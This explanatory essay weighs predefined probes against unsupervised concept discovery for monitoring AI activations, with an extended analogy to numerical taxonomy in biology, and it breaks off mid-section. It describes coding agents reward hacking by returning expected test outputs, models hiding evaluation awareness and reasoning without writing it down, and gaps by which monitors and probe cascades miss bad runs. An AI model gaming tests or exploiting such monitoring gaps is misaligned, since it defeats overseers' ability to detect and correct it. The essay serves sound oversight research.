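# Should the concepts used to monitor AI internals be fixed in advance or discovered from the model?

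## What is an oversight vocabulary, and where do its categories come from?

An oversight vocabulary is the set of categories a monitor uses to report what is happening inside an AI model. A monitor is a program, or sometimes a person, that watches a model so that someone can step in when it misbehaves. Some monitors read only what the model writes and does, while others read its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. Those numbers mean little to a reader until someone sorts them into categories.

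The categories can come from people or from the model. A predefined concept, such as "deception", is one that people define before they look inside the network and then train a detector for. A discovered concept comes from an unsupervised method, which finds categories in the network's activations without labelled examples. People name the concept afterwards, if they can.

### A coding agent that special-cases a test

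A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs with little supervision, might be asked to write a function that automatic tests will check. It could open the test file, find the exact inputs and expected outputs, and submit code that passes by returning those outputs without computing them. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) includes this in its taxonomy of reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. One way to detect it is to hide some of the tests from the agent. The benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) holds back 30 per cent of them, up to a maximum of ten, and counts code as a potential hack if it passes every visible test but fails a hidden one.

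Suppose a monitor reads the agent's activations while the agent writes this code. With a fixed vocabulary of "deception", "sabotage" and "reward hacking", the monitor would return three scores, perhaps high for reward hacking and low for the other two. An engineer could then stop the run immediately. If the vocabulary held only "deception" and "sabotage", the monitor might return two low scores, and nothing in its report would show that a category was missing.

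A discovered vocabulary would produce a longer and stranger report. To use invented examples, it might list "expected values in a test file", "branches that handle one particular input" and "people gaming a metric", along with a few strongly active units that nobody has named. The report may well contain the evidence of cheating, but somebody has to put it together, and most of the items have innocent uses. Honest agents also read test files, so *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* does not count read-only inspection of the tests as hacking.

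### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. A neuron is one of the model's built-in units and contributes a single number to the computation. Reading a network one neuron at a time would be the simplest method, but it can work poorly. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that one neuron may respond to several unrelated kinds of text, because the model represents a very large number of concepts as combinations of neurons.

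Researchers therefore also look for directions. The list of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across many of the numbers, and the point's distance along it is a single score. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire reports a direction it found from simple synthetic code examples. The method, difference in means, subtracts the average activations over one set of examples from the average over a contrasting set.

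To check what the direction stood for, the Goodfire team searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One passage concerned manufacturers who design processors to run fast only during a speed test. Another described a machine-learning system that hid information in its images to cheat at its task. Neither passage is code, so the direction is less likely to be a quirk of the examples used to find it. But the check covers only the highest scores, and a monitor in use also produces middling ones, for which the direction's meaning may be less clear.

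A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a predefined concept in a model's activations. *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking in code, cites earlier uses of probes to study truthfulness and to detect deceptive behaviour. A probe that works shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses it by steering, which means changing the activations along a direction and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

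Unsupervised decomposition begins without a list of concepts. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rebuild activations from a few active units out of many. Each unit, called a latent, is a candidate concept. Another language model then usually reads the texts that activate the latent most and writes a description of it, called a label. Feldhus and Kopf give "legal clauses" as an example.

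*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of units with passages of text. One language model turns an activation into a passage, and a second rebuilds the activation from that passage. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward text that is faithful or easy to understand. The method nevertheless found cases, during a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model internally treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. This result is useful, but it is weak evidence that discovery yields new concepts, because the auditors already had the category of evaluation awareness and could recognise it.

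### Units, names and alarms

Choosing an oversight vocabulary means deciding which units to track, what to call them, and which of them should raise an alarm. A designer can make each decision separately, either in advance or based on the data.

Fixing the units in advance doesn't settle what they should capture. Most probes for reward hacking are trained on examples of hacking. *Breaking Bad* (2026) instead studies an internal state that comes before the hack, a representation that things are "going badly". It builds this representation without any hacking examples, then uses steering to test whether it causes hacking. Both kinds of unit are predefined, but a monitor that tracks the earlier state would report on the agent's situation, possibly before any misconduct, and would presumably also react to agents that are struggling honestly.

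The same category name can cover different behaviours. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, a count that includes runs where the model recognised an evaluation, reasoned about hidden tests or copied a solution from memory. *EvilGenie* counts a run as reward hacking if the solution fails a hidden test or the model edits a test file. Two monitors for "reward hacking" could therefore give different results for the same run even when both work correctly, and the rates they report are not comparable.

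Names that people attach after discovery are no safer to rely on. Feldhus and Kopf recount an early attempt, from 2023, to have GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Each description was scored from 0 to 1 on how well a language model could predict the neuron's activity from the description alone. Only about 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. Describing models have improved since then, but a label is still a hypothesis about a unit, and it depends on which texts the describing model saw.

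Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the company's tests of the model, contains an example of a fixed alarm. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card's procedure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions that Anthropic defined in words. For evaluation awareness, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or higher, against 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. A transcript reaches 6 only if the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model, so the 43 per cent excludes transcripts in which the model recognised the test but did nothing about it. A different cut-off would have produced a different percentage from the same readouts.

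Some monitors already combine discovered and predefined concepts. *hacktrace* mentions a 2026 system that extracts features with sparse autoencoders and passes them to linear classifiers, which watch for reward hacking while the model generates text. The features are discovered from the model, but reward hacking is chosen in advance as the behavior that triggers an alarm. Conversely, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever any unit departs far from its normal range, whatever that unit means.

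These choices are worth separating because an argument about one does not automatically apply to the others. For example, a company has good reason to decide in advance which readings will stop a training run, if only so that nobody can move the threshold after an awkward result. That supports fixing the alarms in advance, but it doesn't settle where the units should come from.

### Components for roles, or roles for components

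Interpretability researchers make a similar distinction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, contrasts concept-based interpretability with reverse engineering. Concept-based interpretability starts with concepts the network might use and looks for components that correspond to them. Reverse engineering splits the network into components, then forms and tests hypotheses about what each one does. For the coding agent, a concept-based researcher would look for components that correspond to reward hacking, while a reverse engineer would start from an active unit and ask what it contributes to the code.

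The case for reverse engineering rests on the claim that models may not use the same concepts as people. Sharkey and colleagues point to image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and to models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. They also cite a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves. Researchers understood that strategy only in retrospect, so it would not have been on a list of concepts to look for.

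These examples show that a model can solve a task in ways its makers did not foresee. They are weaker evidence about oversight, because they concern textures, photographs and arithmetic, while overseers mostly care about conduct, such as whether a model cheats, conceals something or exceeds its instructions. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about such conduct, and Goodfire's direction, with its passages about rigged speed tests, suggests that at least one model represents cheating in a form that people recognise. Whether this holds for most dangerous behaviour is one of the main considerations in choosing a vocabulary. If it does, a well-made list may cover most of what matters. But the list will miss any way of going wrong that people have no word for, and overseers will get no warning that it has.

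Both approaches have weaknesses. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues write that probes need carefully chosen data for well-defined concepts, and that simple probes detect correlations where an overseer would like causes. For reverse engineering, they ask how best to "carve a neural network at its joints" and concede that current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations. A sparse autoencoder always returns a set of latents, so getting latents from one does not show that the network has joints in those places.

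### Why the question has become pressing

Most monitoring today does not involve activations. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI system reviews another's actions and chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it plans. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Saxe, Shlegeris and colleagues recommended investing in this kind of monitoring and warned that it might be fragile.

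Later evidence supports the warning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a 2026 paper by an OpenAI team that includes Pachocki, examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models with stronger initial training do better at unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase models' control over their written reasoning. The team calls both measures imperfect proxies but concludes that together they indicate chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models scale.

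AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The primer warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, also published by AISI, that many of the properties that underpin monitorability are weakening in tests before deployment, some of them faster than the team had expected.

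On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved over the past year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Before that, the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into components. One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey argues that if more of the reasoning goes unwritten, monitoring activations directly becomes more urgent. Lindsey's team specialises in inspecting activations, but findings from OpenAI and AISI also support the argument.

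Losing written reasoning would make the choice of vocabulary matter more, but would not settle it. As long as the chain of thought is informative, it gives overseers a second chance to catch what an internal monitor has no category for. It also helps people label the examples used to train probes, so without it predefined concepts may become harder to build just when overseers need them most. Discovered concepts don't need those labels for training, but someone still has to interpret them, and a readable chain of thought helps with that too.

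Lindsey's update reports that after several incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, Anthropic's team has had to investigate what its models were "thinking" and explain the causes to the public. A vocabulary for that purpose also needs legibility, the degree to which a person can correctly understand and act on what a monitor reports. That person may be an official or a journalist with no training in interpretability.

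### The comparison with systematics

Biologists faced a similar choice in systematics, the study of the diversity of organisms and how they are related and classified. They argued for decades over whether categories should come from prior theory or from data. Numerical taxonomy, which groups organisms by overall similarity across many equally weighted traits, was the most determined attempt to derive categories from data, and it resembles unsupervised decomposition in spirit. Biologists also debated problems that interpretability researchers now face, such as when a part of one organism counts as the same part in another, and what to do with established names when the groups change. Interpretability researchers have not yet developed this comparison at length, so any lesson from biology is an inference that needs to be tested against evidence from AI systems. A classification of organisms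 can be right or wrong about their shared history of descent, but there is no obvious equivalent for two networks that different companies trained separately. However, researchers can steer a network and see within minutes whether a proposed category affects its behaviour, which taxonomists cannot do with specimens.

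## What happened when biologists let the data choose the categories?

Numerical taxonomy began as a protest against expert judgement. In the first half of the twentieth century, a taxonomist typically spent years learning which characters, or observable traits, to trust when comparing organisms within one group. Rohlf and Futuyma, in their National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of the biologist Robert Sokal, give the example of an insect specialist who asserts that genital form is a better guide than wing length. Outsiders could do little to check such claims. The zoologist George Gaylord Simpson set out the steps of classification in 1961, but added that taxonomists follow them with "a good deal of overlapping, jumping, and backtracking". Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, a history of numerical taxonomy, points out that almost all of an expert's practical knowledge lay in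 these departures from the set steps.

### A bet about bees

Three groups of researchers independently arrived at an alternative and published it between June 1957 and July 1958. At Oxford, the biological anthropologist G. A. Harrison wanted a defensible way to choose measurements of fossil skulls, and worked on the problem with the zoologist A. J. Cain. In London, Peter Sneath had sorted 38 strains of the bacterium *Chromobacterium* into two groups and wondered whether the groups were different species. He found that bacteriologists emphasised some characters over others for no clear reason. Sokal, at the University of Kansas, was a statistically minded biologist among traditional insect taxonomists. Sterner describes their shared concern as that of an outsider who wants to use a classification without adopting the private commitments of the specialists who made it. An official who depends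 on an AI developer's account of what its monitor detects is arguably in the same position.

Sokal's contribution started with a bet over lunch that statistics could classify insects more reliably than the experts did. Charles Michener, the department's authority on bees, accepted and supplied data on 122 characters of a group of solitary bees that he had already classified by eye. Sterner reports 98 species, while other accounts of the same data give 97. Sokal had to invent a method and then carry it out with tabulating machines and mechanical calculators.

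The result slightly improved on Michener's own classification, and he accepted it. The two concluded in 1957 that such methods could "remove some of the subjective bias from taxonomy", as the National Academy of Sciences memoir records. That claim was suitably modest, because the study tested only the calculation. Michener had still chosen and recorded the characters and helped to evaluate the outcome. According to Sterner, the pair took a couple of years to realise that they had measured only similarity and had not reconstructed the bees' evolutionary history.

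### From specimens to a tree

Sokal and Sneath turned these early studies into a general method in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963). They wanted a procedure that would work for bees, bacteria or ferns, and they broke it into stages.

The taxonomist begins by choosing the units to classify. Sokal and Sneath gave these the deliberately neutral name "operational taxonomic units" because a unit could be a single specimen, a species or a whole genus. This meant they didn't have to decide what a species is before they started.

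The taxonomist next chooses the characters, which can be any traits that vary among the units and don't follow logically from other traits already on the list. Sokal and Sneath defined a unit character as one that has two or more states and cannot be logically subdivided further within the study. The taxonomist then codes each character as a number, often 1 for present and 0 for absent, and enters the codes in a table with the units along one side and the characters along the other.

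A formula converts this table into a similarity score for every pair of units. The amount of arithmetic grows quickly, since 97 species make 4,656 pairs and each comparison of two bees drew on up to 122 characters. A clustering rule then builds the groups. A simple version joins the two most similar units, treats them as one, recalculates the similarities and repeats until everything belongs to a single tree. The height of each join shows how similar the joined groups are. Taxonomists can then use the tree to write identification keys, and use the keys to place new specimens.

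Sokal and Sneath insisted that each stage of the work use only the output of the stage before it. A taxonomist who disliked the resulting tree had to start again with different specimens, characters or formulas. They thought it circular to let a guess about ancestry shape a classification and then infer ancestry from it. Sterner and Lidgard (2014), in *The normative structure of mathematization in systematic biology*, argue that this one-way procedure was the main difference from the reforms of Ernst Mayr, a zoologist who had tried to base classification on evolution in the 1940s. Mayr's rules needed a human interpreter throughout, whereas numerical taxonomists discussed possible problems only before and after the calculation.

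Numerical taxonomists used algorithms to group organisms by characters that people had already picked out. A sparse autoencoder, an unsupervised method for decomposing a neural network, starts from raw activations and produces latents, which are closer to characters than to groups. It therefore automates the step of picking out characters, which Sokal and Sneath left to specialists.

That step proved hard without specialists. Sokal and a former student, F. James Rohlf, later tested whether people with no training in taxonomy could collect the characters. Two technicians independently described 25 bee species from six specimens of each. In the usual calculations, the genera came out much less distinct than in Michener's data. Sterner writes that the attempt "did not work as hoped". Some of the structure in the original bee tree had evidently come from Michener's skill at spotting useful characters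 or from his existing idea of the genera, but the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

Interpretability researchers can avoid this dependence, because they can record a model's activations without first deciding what to look for. But they still choose which layer to read, which texts to run through the model and how many latents to allow. Any of these choices could affect how clearly a category such as cheating on tests stands out.

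### Why more characters were supposed to help

Sokal and Sneath gave every character equal weight, partly out of fairness, since nobody then had to defend a preference for genitalia over wings. They also had a statistical reason, because they treated an organism's visible characters as a sample of its genes, which biologists of the time could seldom observe directly. On this view, the true resemblance between two organisms was the proportion of matches across the whole genome, and taxonomists had to estimate that proportion from the characters available.

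The argument depended on two hypotheses about how genes relate to characters. The nexus hypothesis was that every character is likely to depend on more than one genetic factor, and that most genes affect more than one character. The nonspecificity hypothesis was that no large class of genes affects only one class of characters, such as behaviour, or only one region of the body, such as the head. If both are true, no character has a special connection to the genome, and one broad collection of characters should be about as good as any other.

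Sokal and Sneath also proposed the matches asymptote hypothesis, that the similarity score stabilises as the number of characters rises. The reasoning is the same as for an opinion poll. Suppose two organisms match on a proportion p of all their characters, and a taxonomist draws n characters at random and independently. The observed proportion will have a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at one half and 122 characters, that is about 0.045, and halving it takes four times as many characters. Sokal and Sneath accepted that even a hundred characters would probably reflect no more than 15 per cent of the genome, but replied that the relative differences between organisms were what mattered, and that a sample could estimate those.

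But a larger sample reduces only random error. If the nonspecificity hypothesis is false, and different genes shape heads and legs, then measuring a thousand features of the head will give a very stable estimate of how similar the heads are, while measuring a thousand features of the legs may give an equally stable but quite different answer. Features are also rarely independent. For example, an insect with long front legs usually has long hind legs. Sterner concludes that the argument from genes proved insufficient, and that no clear replacement has emerged to explain why classifications based on visible traits should converge on a single tree.

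Part of this difficulty disappears for neural networks, because a researcher can record every number in a layer, while biologists had to estimate a hidden genome from a few outward signs. But the results still depend on which inputs the researcher samples. An autoencoder trained on ordinary web text could produce a stable set of latents that represents cooking in fine detail and sabotage hardly at all, and more text of that kind might do little to change this.

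### Three organisms and two coefficients

Even with the characters settled, the similarity formula can change the answer. Imagine three bacteria and eight sugars, with a 1 wherever a bacterium can grow on a sugar and a 0 wherever it cannot:

- X = 11000000
- Y = 11111100
- Z = 00100000

The simple matching coefficient is the share of all characters on which two units agree, whether both have the character or both lack it. The Jaccard coefficient ignores shared absences and divides the number of characters that both units have by the number that at least one has.

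| Pair | Both present | Both absent | Different | Simple matching | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| X and Z | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 0/3 = 0 |
| Y and Z | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

X is closest to Z by simple matching, so a clustering program will join those two first. X is closest to Y by Jaccard, and has nothing in common with Z. Both calculations are correct and use the same data, but only simple matching treats the inability of both X and Z to live on the last five sugars as a resemblance. A biologist would need knowledge of bacteria to decide whether it should count as one. The shared inability might be informative if the common ancestor could use all eight sugars, but it is barely informative if most bacteria can use none of them.

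Equal weighting does not remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide what counts as one character. Suppose another laboratory tests the first two sugars at two temperatures and gets the same results at both. It now has ten characters, and X matches Y on six of them and Z on five. X's nearest neighbour by simple matching has changed from Z to Y, although every character still has the same weight and nobody has learned anything new about the bacteria. Sokal and Sneath's rule against redundant characters was meant to prevent this. It works for traits that logically imply each other, but traits that only tend to occur together are much harder to rule out.

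Shared absences would matter even more with sparse autoencoders, because almost every latent is inactive on any given input. If two passages each activate 50 latents out of 16,000, with no overlap, simple matching gives them a similarity of 99.4 per cent and Jaccard gives zero. Anyone who groups a model's internal states by their latents has to choose whether to count shared absences, and a person who reads only the finished groups will not see that a choice was made.

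### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that using every possible character makes all similarities equal, so biologists cannot escape such choices that way. The result is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The proof starts with n distinguishable objects and counts every possible grouping of them as a property its members share. There are 2ⁿ groupings, since each object can be either in or out. For any two objects, 2ⁿ⁻² groupings contain both, since each of the remaining n − 2 objects can be in or out. That count doesn't depend on which two objects are chosen, so every pair shares the same number of properties.

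Two swans and a duckling can form eight groups, counting the empty one. The swans appear together in two of them, the group of just the swans and the group of all three birds. The duckling also appears with each swan in two groups. A different similarity coefficient won't make the swans more similar to each other than to the duckling. Over all eight groups, simple matching gives every pair a similarity of one half, and Jaccard gives every pair one third.

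So any judgement that some things are more alike than others must give some properties more weight. Numerical taxonomists did this when they chose which characters to list, because every character they left out got a weight of zero. The theorem does not show that all such lists are equally good. Biologists have sound reasons to prefer wing length to the property of being either this particular swan or that particular duckling. But those reasons come from biology, and the clustering program has no access to them.

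A neural network may offer a source of weights that organisms lack. Some changes to a model's activations strongly affect its behaviour and others barely affect it, and researchers can measure this by steering the model. They could then give more weight to differences that alter behaviour. This would be better founded than counting every difference equally, but they would still have to decide which behaviour to measure, because a change in an answer's tone and a change in its honesty may be equally large by any general measure of output.

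### Critics and replies

By November 1970 there were enough objections that the president of the Systematics Association devoted an address to them, titled *Numerical taxonomy*. Mayr had argued in 1965 that characters differ in how much they reveal about ancestry, so experienced taxonomists were right to weight them unequally. On this view, equal weighting discarded hard-won knowledge. In *Rainbow's End* (1968), the Australian botanist L. A. S. Johnson attacked the idea of a best classification. Johnson held that overall similarity has no single value, because it depends on which characters the taxonomist selects and combines, and how.

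The philosopher David Hull pressed a related point in 1970. Pheneticists, as people came to call those who classified by similarity alone, wanted to keep evolutionary theory out of the early stages of their work. Hull doubted that they could. To record wing length in two insects, one must already have decided that the two structures are both wings, and for Hull that decision depends on theory. (How biologists test such decisions is a question about homology, the sameness of parts that comes from common ancestry.)

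Numerical taxonomists' standard check on their trees was the cophenetic correlation coefficient, which compares the similarities implied by a tree with those in the original table. According to Sterner, James Farris found in 1969 that it did not measure what Sokal and Sneath thought it did. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the tree represented the table well, and the table could still have held the wrong characters.

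The pheneticists' best reply was that explicit choices are better than hidden ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021), they complained that disputes in traditional systematics depended largely on the status of the biologists involved. Anyone, however, could repeat a calculation. Sterner and Lidgard add that when every step is written into a program, researchers can trace how a difference in the inputs or the procedure affects the outcome. In the example of the three bacteria, two experts might argue for years about where X belongs, whereas two people with the table can see that they disagree about shared absences.

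This reply succeeds, but it supports less than Sokal and Sneath had hoped. It shows that their method was repeatable, not that it was free of prior judgement. It also gives discovered categories no special advantage in AI monitoring. A developer can publish the definition, training examples and threshold behind a probe for "deception", and outsiders can check and criticise each one. A sparse autoencoder released without its training data and settings would be harder to inspect than that probe, even though nobody chose its categories by hand.

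### Three schools and an uneven outcome

During the 1960s and 1970s, the argument over numerical taxonomy grew into what historians call the systematics wars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three schools. Pheneticists grouped organisms by overall similarity because they doubted that anyone knew enough about ancestry to classify by it. Cladists, who followed the German entomologist Willi Hennig, accepted only groups that contain an ancestor and all of its descendants. Evolutionary systematists, led by Mayr and Simpson, considered both ancestry and a group's distinctive adaptations.

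Cladists largely won, and when biologists name a group above the level of species today, they nearly always mean an ancestor and all its descendants. One reason is that shared ancestry explains why members of a group have traits in common. Mammals have hair and mammary glands because they inherited them from a common ancestor, and a biologist who knows the family tree can work out roughly when each trait appeared. The category "flying four-limbed animals" describes a real similarity between birds and bats, but the two groups evolved flight separately, so common ancestry doesn't explain why both fly.

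The numerical methods of numerical taxonomy survived this defeat. In 1965, Sokal and Joseph Camin published an early computer method for estimating evolutionary trees, and Farris's later work started from the same computational problem. Cladists still put a table of characters into an algorithm and got a tree out, but they changed what the tree was supposed to represent.

They also kept an imbalance between practice and theory. Sterner quotes the botanist Brent Mishler, who estimated that a systematist spends 95 per cent of the time gathering and analysing characters and less than 5 per cent turning the resulting table into a tree. Yet theorists have devoted most of their effort to the tree. Similarly, when researchers compare autoencoder designs, the data and the choice of layer may deserve as much study as the algorithm.

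Similarity-based classification was much more successful outside zoology. Sterner collects estimates that bacteriologists published about 3,000 papers using numerical taxonomy in the roughly thirty years after Sokal and Sneath's book, while botanists published between 500 and 1,000 and zoologists far fewer. These rough counts measure only popularity, but Sterner also credits the method with making the classification of bacteria more objective and repeatable.

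Bacteriologists were probably more receptive because they had less established knowledge to set aside. They had almost no fossils and few visible structures to compare, and their existing classifications were in disorder when Sneath began. A laboratory could run dozens of standard growth tests on each strain and use the results to classify it. Zoologists already had detailed ideas about the descent of many animals, and a method that ignored those ideas seemed like a step backwards. From the late 1970s, gene sequencing gave bacteriologists good evidence about ancestry, and they too began to reorganise their classifications around it.

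If this is right, the case for deriving categories from data is strongest where existing theory is weak. Interpretability seems closer to bacteriology in the 1950s than to zoology, because its decomposition methods still lack solid theoretical foundations. But theory is not equally weak for every concept. People have thought about lying and cheating for a very long time, and those who design monitors for these behaviours can draw on that experience even if they have no theory of networks.

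The lesson from the success of cladistics is harder to apply to a neural network, because a network has no ancestry that could be used to choose between rival groupings. The nearest equivalent is the computation that produces the model's behaviour. Unlike ancestry, a computation can be described accurately at several levels of detail, so there may not be one correct set of categories.

### General-purpose and special-purpose classifications

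Sokal and Sneath took their view of what a good classification is for from the British botanist J. S. L. Gilmour, whom Sneath had consulted. In a 1940 essay, Gilmour argued that taxonomists group living things to make generalisations about them. He called a classification "natural" if it draws on all the attributes of the organisms, which makes it useful for many purposes, and "artificial" if it uses only a few and serves a narrow purpose. An artificial classification can still be sensible, as when a gardener divides plants by whether they tolerate shade.

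Sokal and Sneath wanted natural classifications, and they proposed that a classification is more natural the more statements one can make about its groups. For example, a biologist who knows only that an animal is a beetle can infer many other facts about it. Sokal and Sneath expected that weighting many traits equally would maximise this predictive power. Sterner finds their reasons vague and intuitive, and critics soon objected that the resulting classifications did not serve all purposes equally well.

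A classification can be excellent for general use and still fail at one important task. In the early twentieth century, malaria was common in some parts of Europe and absent from others, although the mosquito *Anopheles maculipennis* was plentiful in both. Entomologists eventually discovered that the name covered several species, some of which prefer to bite cattle while others readily bite people. Because the adults look almost identical, a classification based on overall adult similarity would group them together. A public health officer needs to separate them, and can do so by their eggs, which differ between species.

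A safety monitor can face the same problem. Suppose two runs of the coding agent differ in only one respect out of a thousand, which is that in one run the agent copies the expected test outputs into its program. A comparison that weights every respect equally would treat the runs as 99.9 per cent similar and put them in the same group. Sokal and Sneath's measure of naturalness has a related weakness. It counts every statement equally, but an overseer would rather have one reliable statement about whether a model is concealing something than a hundred true statements about how it handles punctuation.

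This suggests that alarms need a special-purpose vocabulary, because their purpose is narrow, people can state it in advance, and some errors matter much more than others. Taxonomists have long used such vocabularies to identify specimens. A key for recognising a crop pest uses the few characters that reliably pick out that pest, even if they matter little to the overall classification, and a probe for reward hacking does much the same job.

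Investigations are different because the people looking into an agent's unexpected behavior don't yet know which distinctions matter. A vocabulary built around three known harms may contain nothing useful to them. Gilmour's general-purpose classification is most attractive here, since Anthropic's incident investigators have an obvious use for categories that nobody designed for a particular incident.

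General-purpose categories must still be fine enough where harm occurs, and having many of them does not guarantee this. The mosquito case suggests a way to check. Entomologists knew which districts had malaria before they could tell the mosquito species apart, so they could see that their classification was too coarse. Overseers who have a collection of runs with known misconduct can similarly test whether a discovered vocabulary separates those runs from honest ones, but only for kinds of misconduct they have already learned to recognise.

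## What do monitors built on predefined concepts catch and miss?

A probe is built to detect one concept, such as "deception". Its makers use examples to derive a formula that turns activations into a score, so the score's meaning depends on those examples.

### From a definition to an alarm

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. None of these concepts is dangerous in itself, but the paper shows each step clearly.

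The team first defined each concept by listing the features that determine whether a passage belongs to it. It then needed examples with and without the concept that were otherwise alike, because a probe will learn any difference between the two sets. If the ambitious sentences were all longer, for instance, the probe could learn length instead of ambition. The team took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write a pair of new sentences matching the structure of each one. In one pair, one speaker says they aim to reach a million followers, while the other only needs followers to see a post.

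GPT-4o did not always write what the researchers had asked for, so they used a second prompt to have it check every example against the definition. They revised that prompt until GPT-4o's judgements were more than 90 per cent accurate on at least 360 hand-labelled examples. They then kept only the pairs in which one example met the definition and the other did not, which left 11,854 examples for ambition.

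Next, the researchers ran each example through the model they wanted to monitor and recorded its activations at one layer as a list of numbers, x. For Llama-3-8B the list has 4,096 entries. A linear probe has one weight for each entry, which together make up the direction w, and a single extra number b that sets the threshold. Its score is

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for most examples with the concept and close to 0 for most of the others. The probe raises a flag when p is above one half, which happens exactly when w·x + b is above zero.

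Suppose there were only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An input with activations (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is 0.82 and the probe flags it. An input with activations (0.5, 1) scores −1, so p is 0.27 and the probe doesn't flag it. If the designer changed b to −3, the probe wouldn't flag the first input either. Lowering b reduces false alarms but increases misses, and the designer has to decide which is worse.

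The last step is to test the probe on examples it has not seen. On Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe was right 91 per cent of the time at a middle layer and 92 per cent at the final one. Randomly reassigning the "present" and "absent" labels on the training examples reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent, so the probe's high accuracy depended on correct labels.

The researchers also tested a probe on the average of the activations from the model's embedding layer, which represents each token separately, before the model takes context into account. This probe was 87 per cent accurate. Word choice alone is therefore enough to classify most of these short examples correctly, and a high score does not show that the model has inferred that somebody is ambitious.

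Longer texts gave better evidence. In 50 stories of 32 sentences each, ambition appeared only in the two sentences that linked the paragraphs. The output of a probe that read the latest token rose above one half in those sentences and fell afterwards, but the output of one that read the running average didn't show this pattern. But a language model wrote the stories, the training sentences and the test sentences, and Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that their test accuracy may not carry over to truly new data.

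### The cheapest layer

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the company's internal monitoring system. Activation probes form "Layer 0". A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation sit above them, followed by a human response. The system is meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates.

Probes are an obvious choice for the bottom layer because each reading takes only one multiplication per activation and a sum, whereas a reviewing model must process the whole transcript. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that probes can resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) well enough for commercial use, and that they cost orders of magnitude less to run than language-model classifiers. It also reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind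 have both deployed cascades, in which a probe checks the traffic first.

A cascade saves money, but it misses any bad run that the probe misses. Suppose a probe sends the reviewer 2 per cent of all runs, including 90 per cent of the bad ones, and the reviewer recognises 90 per cent of the bad runs it reads. The system then catches 81 per cent of the bad runs, and a better reviewer could not raise that above 90. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic and tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Such audits can find bad runs that the probe missed if they include runs that no probe flagged.

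Goodfire makes a similar argument about cost for its reward-hacking probes. An Anthropic investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read, and having a second language model judge every output is slow and expensive. Goodfire measured hacking in Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss. Developers could use the probes to pause a run, or to find impossible tasks that push models towards cheating.

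This is good evidence that probes add something to a chain-of-thought monitor, but it doesn't show that they could replace one. A probe might find ten hacks that the chain-of-thought monitor missed but miss a hundred that it caught. False alarms are also a smaller problem in Goodfire's setting than in most others, because at least half of all runs involve hacking, so a monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time.

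### Twenty-three small concepts

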